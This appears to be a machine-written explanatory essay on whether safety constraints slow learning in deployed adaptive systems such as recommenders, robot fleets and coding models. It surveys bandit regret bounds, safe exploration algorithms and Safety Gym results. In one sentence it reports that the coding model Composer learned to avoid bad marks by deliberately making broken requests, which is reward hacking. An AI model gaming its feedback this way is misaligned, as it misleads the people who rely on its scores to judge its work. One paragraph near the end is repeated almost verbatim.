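# Do safety constraints slow useful learning in deployed adaptive systems?

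## Adaptive systems, the limits put on them, and how learning speed is measured

An adaptive system keeps changing its behaviour in response to data it gathers while in use, so its mistakes affect real customers, machinery or code. Operators therefore limit what the system may try, how much it may lose, how often it may change and how many people it may reach. People disagree about whether these limits slow learning, partly because they measure different things.

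Recommenders are the most familiar adaptive systems. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe how Netflix's recommenders choose some of what they show partly by chance, and log the probability of each choice with the viewer's response. Robots can also learn in use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran sixteen two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The robots shared one policy, the rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation. The team kept updating the policy from the whole fleet's successes and failures, and it reached an average success rate of 95%. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through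 real-time RL*.

All of these systems have to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action for the information it gives and not because it looks best now. They need to do this because they get data only on the actions they take. A recommender that never shows a film gets no data on whether viewers would have liked it, and more data on the films it does show won't help. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), which reports live experiments on a short-video platform with billions of users, argues that even models built to find new interests stay inside the system's feedback loop if they are trained on the paths users already took through it.

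### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit on what an adaptive system may do, lose, change or reach while it learns.

Some constraints apply to single actions. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test tasks, includes speed limits, penalties for touching the ground with certain limbs, and boundaries that the learner should not cross. The learner in these tasks has an adjustable budget of violations. An operator who wants no violations can add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to failure.

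Other constraints cap the total loss rather than limiting single actions. The loss is usually measured against a baseline policy, a known, acceptable way of acting that the system can fall back on. In *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016), for example, a fictional company can never afford to fall more than 10% below what its existing web page would have earned.

Operators also limit how often or how far the policy may change. In *CORAL* (2026), a language model adjusts the settings of a live video recommender. Each new configuration stays in place for a fixed number of days, long enough for an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions, to measure its effect. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) instead limits how far the policy's choices may shift at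 each training step, because a policy that strays far from the data ends up in situations the system can't predict.

Finally, some limits restrict how many users a new version reaches. A company may show the version to a few per cent of its users and then raise the share in planned steps, which is called a ramp. Often a person has to approve the later steps. *AutoLR* (2026) automates much of the research work behind a recommender, but humans still handle live tests and release to all traffic.

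### Bandits, regret and sample complexity

The simplest mathematical model of learning by trial is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the chosen option's reward. Each option has an average reward, which the learner doesn't know. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new online cinema that must decide which film preview to show to visitors it knows nothing about. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no reaction as 0.

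The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost, added up over time, compared with always making the best choice. If μ* is the average reward of the best option and μ(a_t) that of the option chosen in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Tμ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose the cinema has two previews and expects 10,000 visitors, who click on preview A 10% of the time and on preview B 15% of the time. Always showing B would bring 1,500 clicks on average and always showing A would bring 1,000, so a cinema that sticks with A has a regret of 500, the number of clicks it loses by not always showing B. If it instead shows each preview 500 times and then keeps whichever did better, it loses an average of 25 clicks during the trial. It also has a chance of a little under 1% of picking A by luck, which would lose it another 450 clicks over the remaining 9,000 visitors. Its expected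 regret is therefore about 29 clicks. Shortening the trial to 100 showings of each preview reduces the loss during the trial to 5 clicks, but it raises the chance of picking the wrong preview to about one in seven and the expected regret to about 75 clicks.

Theorists state such results in order notation. For large T, O(√T) means that a quantity stays below some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) means that it stays above one. The notation omits the constant, so it shows how fast a loss grows but not how large it is.

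Belomestny and colleagues show that trying every option a fixed number of times and then committing, as the cinema did, gives regret of order T^(2/3), leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of options. A better method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), scores each option by adding a bonus to its average reward so far. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the option more. The learner picks the option with the highest score, so it returns to options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Regret then grows like √T. Going from 10,000 visitors to a million multiplies the bound for the cinema's method by about 22 and the bound for UCB by 10.

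In a bandit problem, a choice has no effect on later situations. This is roughly true for previews but not for robots, since a robot that drops a cup may then have to work around the broken pieces. A Markov decision process allows choices to affect later situations. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A bandit problem is the special case with one state and one step. Belomestny and colleagues cite a proof that, even without constraints, any algorithm's expected regret is at least of order √(H²SAT) after T steps, for tasks of H steps with S states and A actions.

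A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action and a limit d. The learner must maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below d. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, call this a soft constraint because it holds on average, so a policy that satisfies it can still cause damage on a given day. The gap between d and the expected cost of the safest policy is the safety margin, or Slater constant.

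Sample complexity, the other common measure, is the number of trials a learner needs to find a policy within a stated distance of the best one. Unlike regret, it doesn't account for how badly those trials went. It therefore suits a robot practising in a padded room, where mistakes do little harm, but is a poor measure for a cinema, where mistakes affect paying customers.

### What "slower" can mean

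Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Physical AI*, define a robot's efficiency as the time, data, computation, energy and human effort it takes to acquire and use a skill. "Slower learning" also covers several outcomes. The learner may need more trials, take more calendar time, or reach a lower final level. A constraint can cause any one of these without the others.

A limit on reach can make learning take more calendar time. Suppose the cinema gets 1,000 visitors a day and lets only one in ten into its trial, while everyone else sees A. It still needs 1,000 trials to compare the previews, but they now take ten days instead of one. Of the two standard measures, sample complexity stays the same, but regret over the 10,000 visitors rises from about 29 clicks to 475, because 9,500 of them see the worse preview.

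Robots show something similar. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on fleets of different sizes that learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, with the collection time per robot held fixed. Training with 16 robots gave a success rate of 86.7%, and training with 96 gave 98.3%. The large fleet completed 9,834 attempts in one day, so at the same pace 16 robots would need six days to make as many. Nobody ran the small fleet for six days, so we don't know whether it would catch up. It might not, because 96 robots may also meet a wider variety of failures. Training with only eight robots left the policy worse than it was at the start, so a limit on reach might lower final performance somewhat as well as slow learning.

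A method that needs fewer trials can still take more calendar time. Matsushima and colleagues trained simulated robots with only five to ten policy changes, collecting 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience between changes. When they let a standard algorithm, SAC, update freely, it needed much less experience but changed its policy after every step, for a total of 100,000 to 500,000 changes. If someone had to spend a day checking each new policy before it ran, the checks would take at most ten days for the method that used more experience and more than 270 years for SAC.

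Coursey and colleagues give a clear example of a safety limit lowering final performance. They trained a simulated running robot whose reward grew with its speed, and set a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. PPO, a standard algorithm that did not account for the limit, reached a final reward of 2,079. CPO, which was designed to keep the robot within the limit, reached 1,536. A speed limit reduces the reward a robot can earn by running fast, however quickly it learns. CPO wasn't slow to learn, since all but one of the methods solved the task at the first attempt.

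Their robot-arm experiment is harder to interpret. The arm had to do tasks such as closing a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. PPO succeeded 89% of the time and CPO 85%, but two other constrained methods succeeded only 12% and 1% of the time. These figures are running averages over all of training, so a low one could mean that a method learned the tasks late or never learned them.

### What "useful" adds, and what to compare

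Useful learning is improvement on the task people want done, within the behaviour they would accept. Both halves of that definition change the answer.

The number a system learns from may not measure what people care about. Guo and colleagues point out that a good title can get few clicks because a model placed it badly, and that judging by immediate clicks can discourage exploration and hurt outcomes such as subscriber retention. A system can also raise its score without getting better at the task, and users lose nothing when a constraint slows that kind of learning. Composer, for example, learned to avoid bad marks by deliberately making broken requests.

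Which algorithm learned better on the running robot depends on what behaviour is acceptable. PPO's final reward was about 35% higher than CPO's, but its total cost for breaking the speed limit was 7,368, against 496 for CPO. PPO learned better if the violations don't count, but what it learned is unusable if going over the limit wrecks the robot. Anyone who claims that constraints slow learning therefore has to state how they treat the unconstrained learner's violations.

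A measure of learning speed can ignore safety violations, subtract a penalty for them, or exclude unsafe policies and compare the learner only with the best policy that respects the limit. Coursey and colleagues use a penalty in a method they propose, which subtracts five points of reward for each unit of cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) takes the third approach, tolerating poor performance during learning but requiring safety in every episode. The choice can greatly change the measured loss. If the cinema may not show preview B because B misleads people about the film, its regret against B grows by 500 clicks for every 10,000 visitors indefinitely, while its regret against the best permitted preview is zero. The 500 clicks are still a real loss, but they are lost because of the rule rather than slow learning.

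It also matters when cost is measured. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), benchmarks mostly compare the reward and cost of the final policy, while Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei proposed averaging cost over all of training. For a system already in use, the average over training seems clearly better, because the final-policy measure ignores any harm to people while the system was learning. A learner could cause a thousand accidents before becoming safe and still score well.

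There are roughly three views on how safety constraints affect learning speed. The first is that constraints slow learning, because a system learns about uncertain actions by trying them, and constraints forbid or ration those actions. Wu and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". The second is that the slowdown is small or avoidable. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes this claim, assuming that the learner starts with a safe baseline policy. The third is that constraints can speed up learning by preventing failures that waste trials. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), learners with a safety filter improved faster than learners without one, whose attempts kept ending early when they crossed a boundary.

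## The view that constraints slow learning

An adaptive system gets data only on the actions it takes, so it gets none on actions that a constraint forbids. A forbidden action may be dangerous, or it may be harmless and better than any permitted action, and the system can't find out which without trying it. People who hold this view think that a constraint removes information as well as choices, and that no algorithm can fully make up for the missing information, but they needn't oppose constraints.

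### Full feedback and bandit feedback

An investor who keeps all her money in a savings account can still look up what every share earned that day. Theorists call this full feedback because the learner sees the reward of every option, including those it didn't choose. The cinema has only bandit feedback, because a visitor who sees preview A gives it no information about preview B.

A further rule might require that the learner never fall far behind some default, such as the savings account or preview A. Wu and colleagues summarise earlier work on this rule, including a 2013 analysis by Koolen. With full feedback, the learner can keep its regret against the default below a constant, however long it runs, with almost no increase in its regret against the best option. Roughly, the investor can keep her money in the savings account while she watches the shares, then move it once a share has a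 good enough record.

With bandit feedback, the rule can greatly increase worst-case regret. Lattimore's *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (2015) proves that if a learner with K options and n rounds keeps its worst-case regret against one option down to B, its worst-case regret against some other option is at least of order nK/B. For the cinema, with two previews and 10,000 visitors, nK is 20,000. Dropping constants, a cinema that treats the previews alike risks a regret of about 141 clicks against either. If it insists on losing no more than 10 clicks relative to A, it risks losing 2,000 relative to B. This lower bound holds for every algorithm, so better engineering can't remove it.

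A cap that never grows is a harsh rule, though. The company in *Conservative Bandits* may lose 10% of its revenue, so its allowance grows with every day of trading. A revenue floor like this slows learning much less.

### Linear bandits with a limit in every round

Lattimore's options are unrelated, so data on one doesn't help with the rest. But many real actions are related. An engineer who runs a pump at half pressure learns something about full pressure, so a learner may be able to infer the effects of some actions it isn't allowed to try. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, worked out how far such inference goes when every action has to be safe. One of their motivating cases is a power system whose operator steers customers' demand and must never break the grid's operating limits.

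In this model, an action is a list of numbers x, and its average loss is a weighted sum of those numbers, μᵀx. The learner doesn't know the weights μ. An action is safe if μᵀBx ≤ c, where the learner knows the matrix B and the positive number c. After each action, the learner sees the loss with random noise added, but not how close the action came to the limit. It can still use the losses to learn which actions are safe, because μ determines both the average loss and μᵀBx.

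Suppose a pump's pressure is θ times its dial setting, the pressure must not exceed 1, and output rises with the dial. An engineer who knows only that θ is between 0 and 2 can be certain that settings up to 0.5 are safe. If trials then narrow θ to between 0.9 and 1.1, she can go up to about 0.91. If θ is really 1, the best safe setting is 1, but she has to stay below it while she has any doubt about θ.

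Ordinary UCB avoids this problem because its bonus makes the best action's score very unlikely to fall below its true value, and any action chosen ahead of it must score at least as high. This reasoning fails if the learner isn't allowed to choose the best action. Amani and colleagues call the resulting extra loss the "regret of safety".

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, therefore learns which actions are safe before it tries to minimize loss. In its first phase, it picks actions at random from a small region that is safe for every possible μ. Random choices give information in all directions, while a learner that tried to minimize loss from the start might keep repeating similar actions. In the second phase, it estimates which values of μ are still plausible, keeps only the actions that are safe under all of them, and picks the one with the lowest plausible loss.

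The length of the first phase depends on the slack at the best safe action x*, Δ = c − μᵀBx*. If Δ is positive and the learner is given its value, a first phase of order (log T)/Δ² is enough, so halving the slack makes the phase four times as long. After that, x* is always available, and regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, as it would without the limit.

If the best action lies exactly on the limit, no first phase is long enough to guarantee this. After T′ random trials the learner's estimate of the boundary is still off by something of order 1/√T′, and the proof counts that shortfall in every remaining round. Dropping constants, the total loss is about

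T′ + T/√T′.

Over a million rounds, a first phase of 1,000 rounds gives a loss of about 33,000, one of 10,000 rounds gives 20,000, and one of 100,000 rounds gives 103,000. For T rounds, the best length and the regret bound are both of order T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. The slower T^(2/3) bound also applies if there is slack but the amount is unknown.

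In this model the slow case is also the one in which the constraint matters. The set of actions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available actions is available too. Suppose some forbidden action had a lower loss than x*, and x* had slack. Then the learner could mix in a little of the forbidden action, lower its loss and still respect the limit, so x* would not have been the best safe action after all. Slack at the best action therefore means that the limit rules out nothing better. Whenever the limit does rule out something better, the best safe action sits on the boundary, and the T^(2/3) bound is the one that applies. (With a short list of separate actions there are no mixtures, and the argument fails.)

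### How later algorithms got back to the square root

T^(2/3) is an upper bound on what one algorithm loses. Amani and colleagues left open whether another could do better. There was some reason to hope so, because their proof uses only what the learner found out about the boundary in the first phase, although it goes on learning in the second. The engineer gets a new reading every time she runs the pump near its limit. If her shortfall in round t is 1/√t instead of staying fixed, her total shortfall over a million rounds is about 2,000.

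Several later algorithms have regret of order √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors, but all of them must be given some information at the start. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) gives the learner a baseline action with a known minimum reward and sets the safety floor somewhat below that reward, which leaves room for exploration. The learner mixes the baseline with a random action, keeping the random part small enough to stay above the floor, and expands the set of actions it treats as safe. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) extends this from ellipsoids to general convex sets of actions. Its algorithm also uses the baseline only about log T times, compared with a bound of about √T in the earlier analysis.

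Both papers work mainly with a floor on reward, which is an easier limit than the pump's. Such a floor can never exclude the best action, because that action has the highest reward. Moradipari and colleagues also describe a modified algorithm for the limit that Amani and colleagues studied, with regret of order √T log T.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, achieve √T regret for linear limits that can rule out better actions. Their learner keeps one list of actions that might be safe and another of actions that are almost certainly safe. It chooses an action from the first list as if there were no limit, then scales it down until it falls within the second. The loss from scaling down depends on how uncertain the learner still is about actions in that direction, and taking the scaled-down action reduces that uncertainty. The learner therefore explores in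 the directions it already favors and needs no separate exploration phase.

The result depends on generous assumptions. The learner gets full feedback on the task, meaning that after each round it can work out the loss every action would have incurred, and it also gets a noisy reading of the limit. It starts with a ball of safe actions of radius b. The regret bound is proportional to 1/b, so halving the radius doubles the bound.

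Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), say that knowing a safe action is "absolutely necessary" in their problem because the limit applies from the first round. They also assume that this action stays strictly below the limit.

Even a learner that knows one safe action may be unable to find others. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the only action known to be safe is zero, and the safety limit depends on a weighted sum of the action's components, with unknown weights. At zero the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so however often the learner repeats that action, it learns nothing about whether any other action is safe.

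Their lower bound generalises the example. Suppose the learner knows exactly how every action in some safe set compares with the limit, but cannot tell from this that any action outside the set is safe. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by an amount c*. Then any learner that has to stay safe in every round has a regret of at least c*T after T rounds. If c* is 0.1, that is at least 100,000 after a million rounds. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of the view, because here the constraint stops learning altogether. But it applies only when the safe actions give no further information about the others, and in the linear problems with a ball of safe actions, they do give such information.

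### Good policies that a safe learner never reaches

The same trap appears when actions are settings of a machine. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe. It uses the assumption that similar settings give similar results to calculate which neighbouring settings must be safe, then tries some of them and repeats. The settings it can reach this way make up the reachable safe set.

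A learner that tries only settings it knows are safe can miss the best one. Suppose it is tuning a machine with one dial, whose vibration must stay at or below 5, and it knows that moving the dial by one unit changes the vibration by at most 1. At setting 1 the vibration is 3, so every setting up to 3 must be safe. At 3 the vibration is 4.5, so settings up to 3.5 are safe, and at 3.5 it is 4.8, so settings up to 3.7 are safe. The steps keep shrinking as the vibration nears 5 at setting 4. If the machine vibrates too much between 4 and 6 but runs smoothly and performs best at 7, the learner never reaches 7, because it can extend the safe range only step by step and the settings in between are unsafe.

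*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole policies. Its algorithm, ActSafe, builds a model of how the system responds to its actions and tracks how uncertain that model is. It adds a policy to the safe set if the highest plausible cost of some policy already in the set, plus the most that the two policies' costs could differ, stays within the limit. The paper proves that with high probability ActSafe is safe in every episode and ends up close to the best policy in the reachable safe set. The guarantee doesn't cover better policies outside that set.

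Expanding the safe set also takes trials. ActSafe spends its first episodes on the safe policies with the most uncertain outcomes, whether or not they earn reward, and the number of episodes in its guarantee rises with the number of expansions needed. A learner that only pursues reward may never expand its safe set. As and colleagues similarly object that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

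In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. It also ended with a lower reward than two less careful learners, and the authors say it "pays a price in terms of performance for pessimism". But freedom to break the safety limit helps only if the learner tries informative actions. In a harder cart-pole task with few rewards, a learner that began by choosing actions uniformly at random, without regard to safety, ended up behind ActSafe because its data gave it a poor model.

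### Can a system learn its limits without breaking them?

The pump example shows that a learner can sometimes find a safety limit without crossing it. It can approach the limit from the safe side if safe trials help predict the results of unsafe ones and it starts with a safe action that leaves some margin. Otherwise, it may have to cross the limit to find it.

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) had a simulated hovering craft learn which actions led to failure, with no model of its dynamics. The craft followed an intended policy unless its current estimate of the safety limit ruled that out. Over 20 episodes it gathered 196 samples and failed four times, the last in episode 15. By then its policy differed from the best safe one by 2% on average and by 10% at most.

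It managed this although its estimated safe region was 43% too small. The paper proves that a learned limit only has to allow the best safe action in each state and exclude the failing actions that are closer to the intended policy than that action is (the critical set). This is encouraging for anyone who already has a sensible policy, because they don't need data about most of the forbidden region. When the intended policy was to act at random, however, the craft had to map almost the whole boundary. Four failures matter little in a simulator, but four crashes of a real aircraft would end most projects.

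For tasks in which a simulated robot worked from camera images, As and colleagues also gave every learner a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. They considered it impractical to guarantee safety for a neural network that starts from random weights with no other prior knowledge. The warm-up is a reasonable stand-in for supervised practice, but the safety limit applied only after it.

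A learner that has to estimate a limit can give up reward by being too pessimistic or break the constraint by being too optimistic. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) bases a lower bound on pairs of problems that look almost alike, where the learner can make either mistake. Tolerating a small amount of violation may not help. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) considers two situations whose constraint readings differ only slightly, one of which leaves no slack. When the noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 1, a learner that must keep its total violation below 500 over a million rounds has a worst-case regret of at least 92,000.

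### Returns in Safety Gym and its successor

Safety Gym, released in 2019, is a set of tasks in which simulated robots try to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, measure safety cost separately from return, which is the total reward in an episode.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trained several algorithms on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SAC learned from the reward alone. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, was not given the safety costs and had to infer what was unsafe from 40 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot by keyboard without incurring any cost.

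| Task | SAC, unconstrained: return (cost) | SafeQIL: return (cost) | Human demonstrator: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.47 (49) | 5.27 (34) | 11.39 (0) |
| PointCircle2 | 58.81 (392) | 27.06 (29) | 24.28 (0) |
| CarButton1 | 19.49 (299) | −3.81 (70) | 14.11 (0) |
| CarPush2 | 1.50 (245) | −0.62 (57) | 7.46 (0) |

SafeQIL's return is lower than SAC's on every task, and below zero on two of them. This fits the view that constraints slow learning, but part of the loss probably comes from not knowing the constraint rather than from the constraint itself. On PointGoal1, two other methods that inferred constraints from the demonstrations, ICRL in one of its configurations and VICRL, had both lower returns and higher safety costs than SAC.

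*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) helps to separate the two effects. It compares PPO-Lag, a learner that saw the true costs, with learners that had to infer them from people's judgements of the robot's behaviour. The study included no unconstrained learner. On the Goal task, where the cost limit was 20, PPO-Lag had a return of 23.50 at a cost of 20.70, while RLSF, whose inferred limit was probably too strict, had a return of 5.78 at a cost of 8.20. On the Button task, where the limit was 40, PPO-Lag's return was 8.96 and RLSF's was −2.01. The paper's own method, PbCRL, also had to infer the limit, but its returns were within 3% of PPO-Lag's on both tasks and its costs stayed below the limit. Most of RLSF's loss therefore came from misjudging the limit, and a better method could avoid it.

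The usual reply to the unconstrained scores is that they come from policies nobody would permit. SAC's 19.49 on CarButton1 came with 299 units of safety cost per episode. If only zero-cost behaviour is acceptable, the right comparison is the human demonstrator's 14.11, and SafeQIL, at a cost of 70, isn't acceptable either. This reply is sound for the final scores. The constraint itself causes the gap, just as the cinema loses clicks when it may not show preview B, so the gap isn't a sign of slow learning. On CarPush2 the human also scored about five times as high as SAC, so the unconstrained score isn't an upper limit on what is possible.

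On CarPush2, the human also scored about five times as high as SAC, so the unconstrained score is not the highest possible.

The reply doesn't refute the missing-data argument, which is about how a system learns a good policy. A robot that could crash freely in training but had to obey the limit afterwards might reach the best permitted policy sooner because of its crashes. Final returns can't show whether it would, since they combine the rule's effect on the finished policy with its effect on the data.

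### What this view predicts

If constraints slow learning by limiting data, they should do the most harm to systems that see only the results of their own actions, and much less where a simulator or another system's records can supply results for the forbidden actions. The slowdown should also grow as the best permitted action gets closer to the limit, and shrink as the starting safe region gets larger. If unsafe actions lie between that region and the best permitted policy, performance should level off below what the constraints allow, even with more time.

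The cleanest test would apply the same safety rule to every finished policy and vary only what the learner may do in training. If this view is right, a learner with fewer constraints in training should need fewer trials to reach any given level of performance under that rule.

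## The view that the cost is small or avoidable

People who hold this view accept that a constraint blocks some data, but they think a learner can usually manage anyway. Sometimes it can try risky behaviour rarely enough to stay within the limit. In other cases it doesn't need data from beyond the limit, or it can get that data from a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

### Exploring from a safe baseline

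The strongest theoretical result for this view comes from Huang, Yang and Liang, in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. Their method, SWEET, is for reward-free learning. The learner first explores without a reward and builds a model of where its actions lead. It then receives a reward and uses the model to work out a good policy. Because the reward could be anything, the learner has to learn about everything it might later need, so a ban on some behaviour should hurt it more than most learners. An earlier reward-free method by Miryoosefi and Jin could handle constraints on the finished policy, but it didn't require safe exploration, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out.

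SWEET requires the expected cost of every episode to stay at or below a limit τ, on a scale where no episode can cost more than 1. The learner is given the cost of each action in each state, but not which states its actions lead to. It also starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, where κ is the baseline's margin below the limit.

In each round, the learner updates its model and calculates U for every policy, a bound on the error in the model's predictions for that policy. It certifies a policy as safe if the predicted cost plus U is at most τ. Early on, the model may be too inaccurate to certify any policy, and then the learner runs the baseline. Otherwise it runs the certified policy with the largest U, because it can learn most from that one, and it stops once the largest U falls below a threshold. It needs no random actions in problems with few states, but in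 problems with very many states it also picks a random action at two steps of each episode with probability κ/6, and it certifies policies against a limit slightly below τ to allow for the extra cost.

SafeOpt expands its safe set in much the same way as SWEET, but it can fail to reach safe settings that lie beyond unsafe ones. SWEET avoids this problem because its limit applies to expected cost, so the learner can occasionally run a risky policy.

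Suppose a delivery robot may cause damage on at most 10% of its runs, and its usual route causes damage on 5%. It has never tried a certain shortcut, which might cause damage every time. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its chance of causing damage is at most 0.05(1 − p) + p. This stays within 0.1 if p is no more than about 0.053, so the robot can take the shortcut about once in 19 runs. Once the robot has enough data to establish that the shortcut causes damage at most 20% of the time, it can take the shortcut on a third of its runs. If the shortcut's damage rate turns out to be 10% or less, the robot can take it every time.

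The proof for SWEET relies on mixtures like this one. A mixture's cost is the average of the two policies' costs, weighted by how often each one runs, and its error bound U is at least the same weighted average of their error bounds. So if an uncertified policy has a large U, a mixture containing a little of it also has a fairly large U, and the learner can certify that mixture. Suppose the learner stops when no certified policy has a U above T. Then no policy can have a U above about 2T/Δ, where Δ is the safety margin, because otherwise some certified mixture would have a U above T. The model is therefore accurate even for policies the learner could never have run except as part of a mixture.

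This result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Sridharan and Yoo, whose learner had to choose a safe action in every round. The delivery robot is safe only on average, and on 53 of its 1,000 runs it follows an untested shortcut to the end. That may be acceptable if the damage is a dented parcel, but if it is an injured pedestrian, the operator will probably want a limit of zero, which leaves no margin for tests.

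### How much the margins matter

Without a constraint, SWEET needs at most about HS²A/ε² episodes to learn enough for a policy within ε of the best, in tasks of H steps with S states and A actions. This matches the best earlier method without constraints. If exploration has to be safe, the bound becomes

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²).

If the finished policy has to obey the same limit, 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²Δ²).

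The phrase "nearly no additional" in the paper's title depends on treating Δ and κ as constants. But neither can be larger than the limit τ, so a strict limit makes both small. Suppose the delivery robot's safest possible route causes no damage, which makes Δ 0.1. Suppose also that κ is 0.05 and the learned policy must be within 0.05 of the best. Leaving out HS²A, which is the same in all three cases, the bound is 400 without a constraint, 80,000 with safe exploration, and about 4 million if the finished policy must also be safe.

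A more demanding accuracy target makes κ matter less, since 1/κ² doesn't depend on ε, but the factor of 1/Δ² remains. That factor is 100 here, which would turn a week of exploration into almost two years. κ matters more in the version for very many states, where the bound is of order 1/(κ²Δ²ε²) + 1/κ⁴, so a baseline close to the limit slows learning at every level of accuracy. Huang and colleagues also report that this version beats earlier unconstrained methods, but their comparison sets both margins to 1, and the gain comes from a better way of bounding the model's errors.

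These are upper bounds, so the real slowdown might be much smaller, but it can't always be negligible. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that in the worst case, the number of trials needed to find a near-best policy that obeys the limit grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Their lower bound holds even for a learner that may test any action in any state, so part of the slowdown comes from having to deliver a safe policy and would remain even with freer exploration. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) avoids the 1/Δ² factor only when the policy may exceed the limit slightly.

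Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, separate the effects of the two margins. They study regret in problems where the reward can change arbitrarily between episodes and the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Their algorithm first looks for a safer baseline. It picks the policy that might have the largest margin and mixes it with the old baseline, as the delivery robot does with its shortcut. It stops once it has a policy whose margin is provably at least half the largest possible, and this becomes the new baseline. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, regret over T episodes is then of order

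√T/Δ + 1/(κΔ).

If constants are ignored, regret over a million episodes with Δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01 is about 11,000, compared with 100,000 for a method that keeps the old baseline and 1,000 without a constraint. Only 1,000 of the 11,000 comes from starting with a poor baseline.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this order. For the √T/Δ term, they compare two problems that differ only in the cost of one high-reward action. The action's average cost is exactly at the limit in the first problem and above it by an amount of order 1/√T in the second, a difference too small for the learner to detect reliably in T episodes. To be safe in the second problem, the learner must give lower-reward actions a probability of order 1/(Δ√T) in every episode. It must therefore do the same in the first problem, where this is unnecessary, and loses reward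 of order √T/Δ over T episodes.

So this line of theory supports a weaker claim than the one in the SWEET paper's title. A safety limit needn't change how the number of trials grows with the size of the task or the required accuracy, but it multiplies that number by a factor that can be large when the limit is strict.

All these methods also need a safe baseline with a known margin. Huang and colleagues argue that many engineering systems already have a baseline, such as rule-based driving software or a mobile network tuned by experts. This assumption seems fair for deployed systems, which usually have an older version to fall back on. But someone still has to estimate the baseline's margin before learning starts, and an overestimate would invalidate the guarantee.

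SWEET also explores without regard to reward, which is a problem for deployed systems. A recommender that spent months showing people whatever it was least sure about could achieve excellent sample complexity but lose its subscribers.

### When the learner already has a perfect filter

Mixing in a risky policy does not work if a failure must never happen. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by passing every action through a safety filter.

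A car speeding towards a wall may be unable to stop in time even though it hasn't hit anything yet. A filter therefore has to intervene early enough to keep the system in states from which it can avoid failure forever. The largest set of such states is the maximal safe set. A perfect filter replaces every action that might take the system out of this set and leaves all other actions alone.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. If the learner proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, the learner gets the reward and the next state that result from braking, and it records them as the result of its own proposal. This gives a new Markov decision process, which they call the filtered MDP, and they prove three claims about it:

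- The system never fails during training, whichever algorithm does the learning.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered one, if it still explores enough there.
- A policy within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as it runs with the filter on.

The proof of the third claim is short. The value V of a state, meaning the total future reward that the best policy can expect from it, satisfies the Bellman equation:

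V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the filtered process, the learner may propose any action, but only safe actions run, and any safe action it proposes will run. The maximum is therefore over exactly the safe actions, as it would be for a learner that knew the rules and chose only safe actions. Both problems have the same equation, which has only one solution because γ is below 1.

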